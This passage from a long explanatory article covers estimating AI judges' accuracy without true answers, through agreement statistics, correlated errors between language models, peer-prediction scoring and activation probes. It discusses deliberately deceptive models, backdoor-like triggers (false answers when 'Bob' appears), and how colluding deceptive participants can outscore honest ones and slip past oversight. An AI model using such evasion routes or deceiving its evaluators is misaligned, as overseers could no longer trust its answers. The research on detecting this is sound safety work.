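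Dawid and Skene instead used expectation–maximisation, the procedure behind the EM posterior method described earlier. It can start from the majority vote as a rough guess at the true answers. Jaffe and colleagues point out that the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall.

### Why two judges aren't enough

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain the need for a third judge by counting unknowns. Each judge has two unknown error rates, one for each true answer, and the share of questions whose true answer is "yes" is also unknown. With two judges, that makes five unknowns. Their answers can combine in four ways, but the shares of questions in the four combinations add up to 100%, so the data give only three independent numbers. With three judges, there are seven unknowns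 and seven independent numbers.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without a third. They apply both tests to two groups of people with different rates of disease. If each test's error rates are the same in both groups, the results give six independent numbers, enough to estimate the six unknowns. They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from a school district and a sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Earlier researchers had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, and found that the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

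This method still requires the two tests to make independent errors. Hui and Walter consider that assumption reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It isn't reasonable for a student that learned from its supervisor's labels, so splitting the questions into two groups can't replace the third judge.

### What copying does to the estimates

In the earlier example, the student is right 85% of the time, its supervisor is right 80% of the time, and the two agree on 90% of questions. If a third judge is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs, the edges of the student, supervisor and third judge are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

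| Pair | Agreement | Average product | Product if all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student and supervisor | 90% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Student and third judge | 67.5% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Supervisor and third judge | 65% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The same formula now gives the wrong accuracies:

| | Estimated edge | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | √(0.80 × 0.35 / 0.30) = 0.97 | 98% | 85% |
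| Supervisor | √(0.80 × 0.30 / 0.35) = 0.83 | 91% | 80% |
| Third judge | √(0.35 × 0.30 / 0.80) = 0.36 | 68% | 75% |

The formula treats the extra agreement between student and supervisor as a sign that both are accurate, so it raises its estimates of their accuracy. Those higher estimates would imply more agreement with the third judge than there really is, so the estimate of the third judge's accuracy has to fall. An evaluator who weighted the votes by these estimates would count the student's answer as 58-to-1 evidence, when it should count as less than 6 to 1.

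Walter and Irwig warn about this mistake, in which an observer looks less skilled only because the others share errors. In one example, three experienced readers checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Walter and Irwig estimated that two readers each missed about a quarter of the cases of thickened lung lining, while the third missed 36%. The third reader may have been less accurate or used different criteria, or the other two may have made the same errors as each other.

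Judges' errors can be related even if no judge copies another, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the questions are so easy that all three judges get them right, and each judge gets the rest right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is 80% accurate overall, but the formula gives 86%.

Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which reveals the problem. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses such results to reject trios whose errors are too closely related. If the student above were right 90% of the time and nothing else changed, the formula would put its accuracy at 102%. But estimates of 98%, 91% and 68% are all possible, so this check would miss the copying. The trios that survived further screening sometimes gave estimates within about 1% of the truth, though even slightly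 related errors remained hard to handle.

With a fourth judge, there are 15 independent numbers and only nine unknowns, so the evaluator can test whether any set of error rates fits all the data. Walter and Irwig caution that this test can easily miss related errors and that a poor fit can have other causes.

### What the third judge can still show

Copying raises the agreement between student and supervisor, but it doesn't change how often either of them agrees with an independent third judge. If c is the third judge's accuracy, then

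student's agreement with third judge − supervisor's agreement with third judge = (2c − 1) × (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 percentage points, the difference between 67.5% and 65%. As long as the third judge does better than guessing, it agrees more often with whichever of the two is more accurate.

The third judge provides the outside information that was missing when we reversed the true answers to the 100 disputed questions. The student is right on 75 of them and the supervisor on 25, and the third judge sides with the student on an average of 62.5. If the true answers were reversed, it would side with the supervisor on an average of 62.5. A judge who guessed would side with the student that often in only about one trial in a hundred, so 1,000 questions are probably enough. A third judge with 60% accuracy would side with the student on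 an average of only 55, and the evaluator would need many more questions.

If evaluators also know the third judge's accuracy, perhaps from a sample of true answers, they can calculate the other two accuracies. Dividing the average products of 0.35 and 0.30 by the third judge's edge of 0.5 gives edges of 0.7 and 0.6, or accuracies of 85% and 80%.

This method fails if the third judge shares the supervisor's errors. Suppose the third judge is right on only 40% of the 75 disputed questions that the supervisor got wrong, but on 75% of the 25 that the supervisor got right. It then sides with the student on only about 36 of the 100, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the supervisor is more accurate. The evaluator can't detect this mistake from the three judges' answers alone.

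### How often do language models make the same errors?

The easiest third judge to find is another language model, but language models share many errors. In the study by Kim and colleagues described earlier, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared errors as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever the key itself was wrong.

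Two studies from 2026 express shared errors as a loss of votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they give about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses.

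| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, each with 2 kinds of prompt | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

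The last column shows how much information the votes contain, not how accurate the majority is. The majority vote was right 93% of the time for the three frontier models, slightly more often than for the mixed panel of 11.

In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall from independent voting. Some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings, because the "true" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes when models compared pairs of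 responses.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which also applies Dawid and Skene's method to language models, notes that a panel's votes look equally certain whether the panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

The frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right about 92% of the time. We estimate that, with an error correlation of 0.56 between each pair, the three-judge formula would put their accuracy at about 97%. That implies an error rate of about 3%, when the true rate is about 8%. These models came from three different companies, so choosing judges from different developers doesn't ensure independence. Shared difficulty didn't seem to explain the correlated errors, because the correlation hardly changed on this test when the researchers adjusted for how hard each question was for the open-weight models. But that adjustment may not capture what is hard for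 stronger models.

A weaker model can therefore be a better third judge than a stronger one. The error correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight model was only 0.07. The open-weight models were right about 66% of the time, so using one to judge our student and supervisor would shrink the expected difference in agreement from 2.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The evaluator would need more questions to detect this difference, but would be less likely to attribute the error to the wrong model.

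Models can also agree with one another about qualities that people judge differently. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. If all the raters measured the same quality and made independent errors, the correlation between a model's scores and a person's should be about the square root of the correlation between two models times the correlation between two people.

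| What the raters judged | Between models | Between people | Between models and people | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The correlation between models and people is well below the expected value on the two more subjective questions, and slightly closer to it, though still below, where raters could check the answer. The gap could come from errors the models share, errors the people share, or both. Adding more models to the panel doesn't remove the gap. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average of several models moved towards the models' shared view, not the people's.

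### Alarms that don't assume independence

Corrada-Emmanuel's alarms for AI judges go off when the judges can't all be meeting a required accuracy. The alarms avoid the problem of related errors because they only rule out results that contradict the judges' answers, and don't estimate any judge's accuracy.

Suppose a judge accepts four of ten programs and rejects six. Those counts rule out a result in which seven programs are correct and the judge is right about three of those and one faulty program. If only one of the six rejections was right, the other five rejected programs were correct, so the judge accepted only two of the seven correct programs, not three. In Corrada-Emmanuel's version of this example, 286 results are conceivable before we see the judge's answers and 35 afterwards.

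With several judges, the alarm checks, for every possible number of correct programs, whether all the judges could meet the requirement. It goes off only if they couldn't for any of these numbers. One of these numbers is the true one, so a panel that meets the requirement can't cause a false alarm. This holds even if the judges share errors, because the check also covers the results in which they do.

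The alarm can't show which judge is at fault. It also misses errors that the judges share, so a student and supervisor that always agreed would never set it off. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, notes that an evaluator can add a proposed answer key as another judge, but the alarm still won't go off if the key contains the same mistakes.

The reasoning behind the alarm is sound, but the published example appears to be wrong. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses, choosing the first, the second or a tie. One grader chose the first 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while the other's counts were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that at least one grader must be less than 50% accurate on some kind of verdict. But if the true counts were 6, 15 and 4, one grader could be right on 5, 10 and 4 of them and the other on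 4, 15 and 3, making both at least two-thirds accurate on every kind of verdict. This is also consistent with the graders' verdicts on the individual pairs, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off.

### Answers that contradict each other

Judges can reveal errors even when they answer different questions. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that sorts noun phrases into categories. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one is wrong. Every cat is an animal, so there is also an error if one classifier labels a phrase as a cat and another labels it as not an animal. Rules like these can prove that an error occurred, which scoring answers by how well they predict other answers cannot do.

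The method combines such rules with the assumption that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. On four real datasets, its accuracy estimates were within a few percent of the true values. The rules can also help with the earlier problem that judges who are mostly wrong agree as often as judges who are mostly right. If we reversed every answer, a phrase labeled as neither a city nor an animal would be labeled as both, which the rules forbid. A phrase labeled as only one of them would switch to the other, which the rules allow.

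A supervisor can still be wrong without breaking any rule. The reviewer who rejects every recursive program is consistent until the evaluator adds a rule that programs with identical behaviour must get the same verdict. If the reviewer then rejects a recursive program but accepts a version of it written with a loop, one of the verdicts must be wrong. The rule doesn't show which, so somebody still has to check whether the program works.

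## Can answers be scored by how well they predict other answers?

Economists face a similar problem with reviews, where nobody can check whether a reviewer's opinion is honest. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed *peer prediction*, which pays reviewers for how well their answers predict someone else's. Paying reviewers to agree with one another instead would give a diner who disliked a popular restaurant a reason to praise it.

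Suppose diners like 80% of their restaurant meals. The next diner has an 85% chance of liking a restaurant if the previous one liked it, and a 60% chance if the previous one disliked it. If a review website rewarded matching reviews, a diner who disliked the food would do better to write "liked". Peer prediction instead converts each review into a forecast that the next diner will like the restaurant, 85% for "liked" and 60% for "disliked". It then scores the review by the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next diner's actual review. A diner who disliked the food can expect −0.67 for an honest review and −0.86 for a false one. Honesty is then an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest.

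The website has to know these percentages in advance. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by asking people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Answers score highly if they are more common than people predicted, so someone with a minority view still has a reason to state it.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a related voting method with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to say yes. On average, people predict that only 8% will say no. Because 20% actually do, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method picks it. The method works because people who know the answer also know about the common mistake.

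### Scoring one model's answer with another's

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question, and a separate model, the *expert*, predicts their answers:

1. Choose one participant as the *source* and another as the *target*.
2. Show the expert the question and measure the probability it gives to the target's actual answer.
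3. Add the source's answer to the prompt and measure that probability again.
4. Give the source the score ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).
5. Repeat for every pair of participants and every expert, and average each source's scores.

The expert's prompt includes three earlier questions with the participants' answers, so the expert can learn how the target tends to respond. It never has to determine which answer is right.

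Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.25 at first. If an honest source's answer raises this to 0.60, the source scores ln(0.60/0.25), or about +0.88. If a deceptive source's answer lowers it to 0.20, that source scores ln(0.20/0.25), or about −0.22.

If only two participants are compared, an ideal expert gives both the same score. By Bayes' rule, if the source's answer makes the target's answer 2.4 times as likely, the target's answer also makes the source's 2.4 times as likely. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can help the expert predict a less informed target, but not the other way round, and this isn't true of a single pair. With an ideal expert, a better-informed participant can score higher only when there are at least three, because its answers can reveal more about everyone else's. In practice, the method often picked out the honest model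 from a pair, so something else must be helping, perhaps inconsistencies in a small expert's predictions.

### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof assumes that each participant has a private answer, and that all participants and experts agree on how likely every combination of private answers is. The algorithm doesn't need these probabilities.

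"Honest" here means reporting one's private answer, which may be wrong. The proof relies on the fact that altering an answer by a fixed rule can't add information about other people's answers, but it might not remove any either. For example, if every participant reversed its yes/no answers and the experts expected this, the scores would be the same.

Under a second theorem, honesty is approximately an equilibrium even if participants and experts have different expectations, provided that both groups are large and come from the same varied population. Suppose there are four possible answers, everyone always gives each at least a 1% chance, and we want 95% confidence that lying gains at most 0.1 points. The theorem's formula then requires roughly 7,500 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may well be enough, but the main training experiment had four participants and one expert,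 so we can conclude little about it from the theorem.

Both theorems also assume that participants can report exactly what they believe. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers graders who form a precise view of an essay's quality but can only report "high" or "low". Many methods reward honesty when graders have just two possible opinions, but they fail here because a grader near the dividing line may gain by misreporting.

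### Deceptive models and small experts

The experiments used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including maths, medicine and law. Participants wrote out their answers, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

In the training experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Separately, four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them told to deceive, answered questions, and an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the less accurate model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of its lost accuracy, and more than when a model of 0.135 or 7 billion parameters judged the answers directly.

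The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The method therefore seems to have restored honesty that the earlier training had removed. There is no sign that it also corrected the original model's genuine errors.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest from deceptive participants. Direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. They suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself and so relies more on the source, which makes an honest source more helpful and a deceptive one more harmful.

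The pattern is less regular in a test that compared an honest copy of a model with a deceptive one. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions when the participants had 3 billion parameters, and on 54% when they were the same size as the expert. But a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher on 81% of questions when the participants had 1.5 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44% when they had 7 billion.

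The method may work because honest answers resemble one another and usually form the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants and, separately, with participants from different model families. Larger gaps still helped. They found the same trend with the reading model from Wen's earlier experiment, which was not told to deceive.

Telling right answers from wrong ones proved much harder. The correlations between each answer's score and whether it was right were:

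| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no outcome. That lowers correlations somewhat, but it can't make them negative, and with the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Averages over whole subjects look better in mathematics and biology, where the correlations between score and accuracy were 0.80 and 0.82, but the correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

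The scores also depend on which other models are in the group. A developer can use them to compare a new model with its predecessor, and Qiu and colleagues suggest combining many comparisons into ratings like those used in chess. But a rating doesn't measure how often a model is right, so the best model in a poor group may still be wrong most of the time.

### When participants lie together

The theorems cover the case where one participant lies and the rest stay honest. If several lie in similar ways, their answers can predict one another. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues describe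 protection against collusion as an open problem.

### When participants learned from the same supervisor

This can go wrong even if no participant colludes or lies. Suppose 100 of 200 programs are correct, and 20 of the correct ones use recursion. A reviewer rejects all the faulty programs and those 20. Three participants have learned to copy this reviewer exactly, and a fourth can always tell which programs are correct. The expert can't judge programs, but it knows how the participants' answers are related.

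On each of the 20 correct programs that the reviewer rejects, the copies answer "faulty" and the truthful participant answers "correct". The copies reject 60% of all programs, so the expert starts by giving a copy's answer of "faulty" a probability of 0.60. Another copy's answer raises this probability to 1 and scores +0.51, while the truthful participant's answer lowers it to 0.20 and scores −1.10. Over all 200 programs, the copies average 0.59 and the truthful participant 0.42, so training on these scores would favour the reviewer's mistake.

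The truthful participant could score better by explaining itself. If it wrote that the program works but uses recursion, the expert could predict that the copies would reject it. Informed people have the same advantage in the Philadelphia example. But a participant that says what the reviewer would say helps the expert just as much, so a human simulator would not score higher by becoming truthful.

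Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this weakness is general. In their example, students who grade one another's essays could agree because they all read carefully or because they all glanced at the length and formatting. Any method that uses only the students' reports, and doesn't know in advance how their observations are related, will sometimes reward glancing at least as well as careful reading. If careful reading takes effort, then in some cases every student is better off glancing. Qiu's theorem avoids this conclusion because it assumes that each participant has only one private answer. Gao and colleagues recommend comparing some of the reports with trusted grades, and show that under certain conditions, adding peer prediction increases the number of trusted grades needed.

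Language models have plenty of shared information to coordinate on, and Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors even among models from different companies. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models random strings of characters and asked them to pick A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, even though there was no right answer. The researchers also found that models predict other models' answers better than they identify the truth. In their tests on factual, commonsense, expert-level and forecasting questions, neither choosing the surprisingly popular answer nor any other voting method consistently beat taking a single answer from a model.

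### Removing the supervisor's influence

Developers usually have the supervisor's labels, so they could look for agreement that those labels don't explain. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed such a method to detect paid annotators who copy answers from a chatbot. The employer asks a chatbot the same questions and groups them by its answer. Within each group,

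score = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions

Suppose we group the 200 programs by the reviewer's label instead. The reviewer rejected 120, and the copies call all of them faulty. Within this group, any two copies give the same answer whether they are judging the same program or different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0 and no longer gain anything from the reviewer's mistake.

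The truthful participant also scores 0, because no other participant's answers reflect what it knows. If a second participant knew the truth, the two would agree on all 120 programs, but their answers to different programs would match only 72% of the time, giving a score of 0.28. The method therefore needs at least two participants with information that didn't come from the supervisor. It also rewards them for sharing a misconception from another source, such as their pretraining data.

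Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models. After they adjusted for a chatbot's answers, people's answers were still more strongly related to each other than separate answers from the same chatbot were, though the chatbot's answers usually remained somewhat related. They conclude that the method can catch people who copy some of their answers, but that catching people who combine their own judgement with a chatbot's in more complicated ways may require checking many answers against the truth.

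### A truth serum as a training reward

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used Prelec's truth serum to train models to be less sycophantic. For each true/false question, a model wrote 64 responses after reading a user's opinion. Each response included an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The reward was higher when the answer was more common among the 64 than the responses had predicted, and when the prediction was accurate.

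On 100 test questions, the user's opinion changed 23% of a 3-billion-parameter model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. The model's accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. But the same training produced no significant improvement on these questions in three of the other four models tested. On the first model, rewarding only the predictions, regardless of the answer, worked nearly as well, which the theory can't explain. The researchers ran each version only once.

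Mytsyk and colleagues warn that the reward favours what the model already believes, so it would preserve a false belief. If all 64 responses confidently give the same answer and predict that all the others will too, each earns zero. The model then learns nothing from that question, even if the answer is a mistake it learned from its supervisor.

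## Can the model's internal activations show that it knows better?

A student that repeats its supervisor's error may still have worked out the right answer. Each layer of a language model computes numbers, called *activations*, as the model processes a text, and a probe might find the right answer in them even when the output is wrong. Burns and colleagues argued in 2022 that a model may represent the truth internally even if its training rewards false output, because knowing what is true helps it predict text.

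The weak-to-strong experiments offered some evidence that activations can show a model knows better, since probes trained on the students' activations were right more often than the students. But the researchers trained those probes with true answers to the same kind of question. Developers who lack such answers have to train a probe on other questions, or without any answers, and the probe may then learn the supervisor's opinion, as the student did.

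### Models that go wrong when "Bob" appears

Mallen and colleagues tested probes on models they had trained to give false answers on cue. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 models. The training labels were true when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a false rule when it contained "Bob", such as labeling a sentence by whether it contains "not" or "never". Bob is in effect a supervisor who makes systematic errors, which the model repeats only when his name appears.

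The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the true answer and the model's output are the same. A probe could therefore learn to track either one, just as the reporter in the diamond vault example could become a direct translator or a human simulator. The researchers then applied the probes to Bob's prompts, where the true answer and the output differ, to see which one each probe tracked.

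The researchers scored each probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The floor was the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling was the score of a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap.

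Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. They could identify this layer without Bob's prompts.

Probing is probably easier in this setup than it would be in practice, because the fine-tuning that taught each model Bob's rule also taught it the true answers under Alice's name. A student model trained only on a supervisor's labels isn't also trained on the true answers.

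### Detecting that something is different

Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without determining the correct ones. They recorded the probe outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new prompt were from that pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

The 2023 result has not held up well. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were simply flagging any name other than "Alice". They repeated the experiment with 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names absent from their reference data. Detection became harder on most tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors' average scores were 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic tasks but only 0.42 to 0.53 on the others. On some of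 the latter, the model had barely learned Bob's rule, so there was little to detect, but detection was also poor on two tasks where it had learned the rule.

A detector may score well without detecting errors. On Mistral 7B, one detector scored 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer and 0.79 where they didn't. It was detecting that the model was in its "Bob" mode, whether or not this led to a wrong answer.

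### Finding the truth from consistency alone

The 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues introduced *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), which trains a probe without any true answers. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes/no question, the researchers write one text that answers "yes" and another that answers "no". They subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training minimises the sum of two terms:

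consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, a probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, which the second term penalises. For "Are cats mammals?", the terms come to:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
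| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The last row gets the same score as the first even though it implies that cats aren't mammals. CCS can divide answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose the labelling with the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

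CCS did less well on the models with Alice and Bob. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. A method that needs no labels is mainly useful because it can train on questions people can't answer, but here doing so made CCS worse.

### Other features are just as consistent

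Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no feature of the question can satisfy these terms perfectly, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model other than truth would. For example, if a probe sets p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 whenever the supervisor would say yes, and reverses them otherwise, the terms add up to zero. The supervisor's opinion is as consistent as the truth, because someone who believes that a program works also believes that "the program doesn't work" is false.

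The proof shows that such a probe scores perfectly, but it doesn't show that training will find it. To test whether it does, the researchers asked a language model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. CCS and two similar methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

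A more realistic version described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and added her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. In another test, the prompt described Alice's general views but not her answer to the question. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts that those views concerned, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

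The activations still contained information about the reviews, but Alice's opinion stood out more. Farquhar and colleagues expect similar problems with more sophisticated methods, because a model can represent both what it knows and what someone else knows.

### Labels that predict one another

A different approach uses consistency across questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that make sense together. It works with the model's predictions rather than its activations, and gives a set of labels the score

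score = α × Σ ln P(label | question and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where P is the model's probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high if the model can guess each label from the rest. Without the second part, marking everything "true" would do well. Suppose 50 questions each have two conflicting answers, and the model becomes 99% sure of each "true" label after seeing 99 others. The first part is then 100 × ln 0.99, or about −1. If the correct labels are each 90% predictable, they get −10.5. But marking everything "true" also creates 50 contradictions, so with α = 1 its score falls to −51 and the correct labels win.

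Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
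5. Once the search ends, fine-tune the model on the labels.

On maths solutions and questions about common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on true answers, although a smaller model did somewhat worse on the misconceptions. It also worked well where people were poor supervisors. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five annotators identified the man's post only 60% of the time, while ICM reached 80%, the same as with true labels. Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, but it was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

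ICM can find only concepts that the model already has. When researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance at identifying the preferred poems. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods like ICM as searching for the behaviour that is jointly most probable according to the pretrained model. This could be a weakness when a misconception is common in human writing, because answers that reflect it may also predict one another. ICM's good results on common misconceptions suggest that it doesn't always fail this way, at least when the model has also been trained on the corrections.

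### What happens when a professor has an opinion?

Another option is *easy-to-hard* training, which uses questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that the result carries over to harder ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this, CCS and several other methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In place of ICM, they used a method that takes less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels. In this method, a model repeatedly relabels examples, using its previous labels as a guide.

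Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. The researchers added a line such as "a professor said the answer is 50", which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when the researchers added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense.

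A professor's answer is normally good evidence, so some of the loss may be reasonable. But a method for finding the truth where supervisors fail has to work when a supervisor sounds reliable but isn't.

Stating clearly in the prompt what to look for didn't solve the problem. One dataset contained political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. With online comments, most methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly find whichever feature is most *salient*, meaning the one that stands out most in the model's activations.

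The researchers found two other weaknesses. When the methods had to recognise malicious computer commands after training on examples of which at least 99% were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion one. The methods were also about as confident on political questions with no correct answer as on maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's summary, reports that one method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining several probes, or combining CCS with easy-to-hard training, helped only sometimes. Developers who have no correct answers to check against might not notice any of these failures.

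### Probes for facts can miss deference

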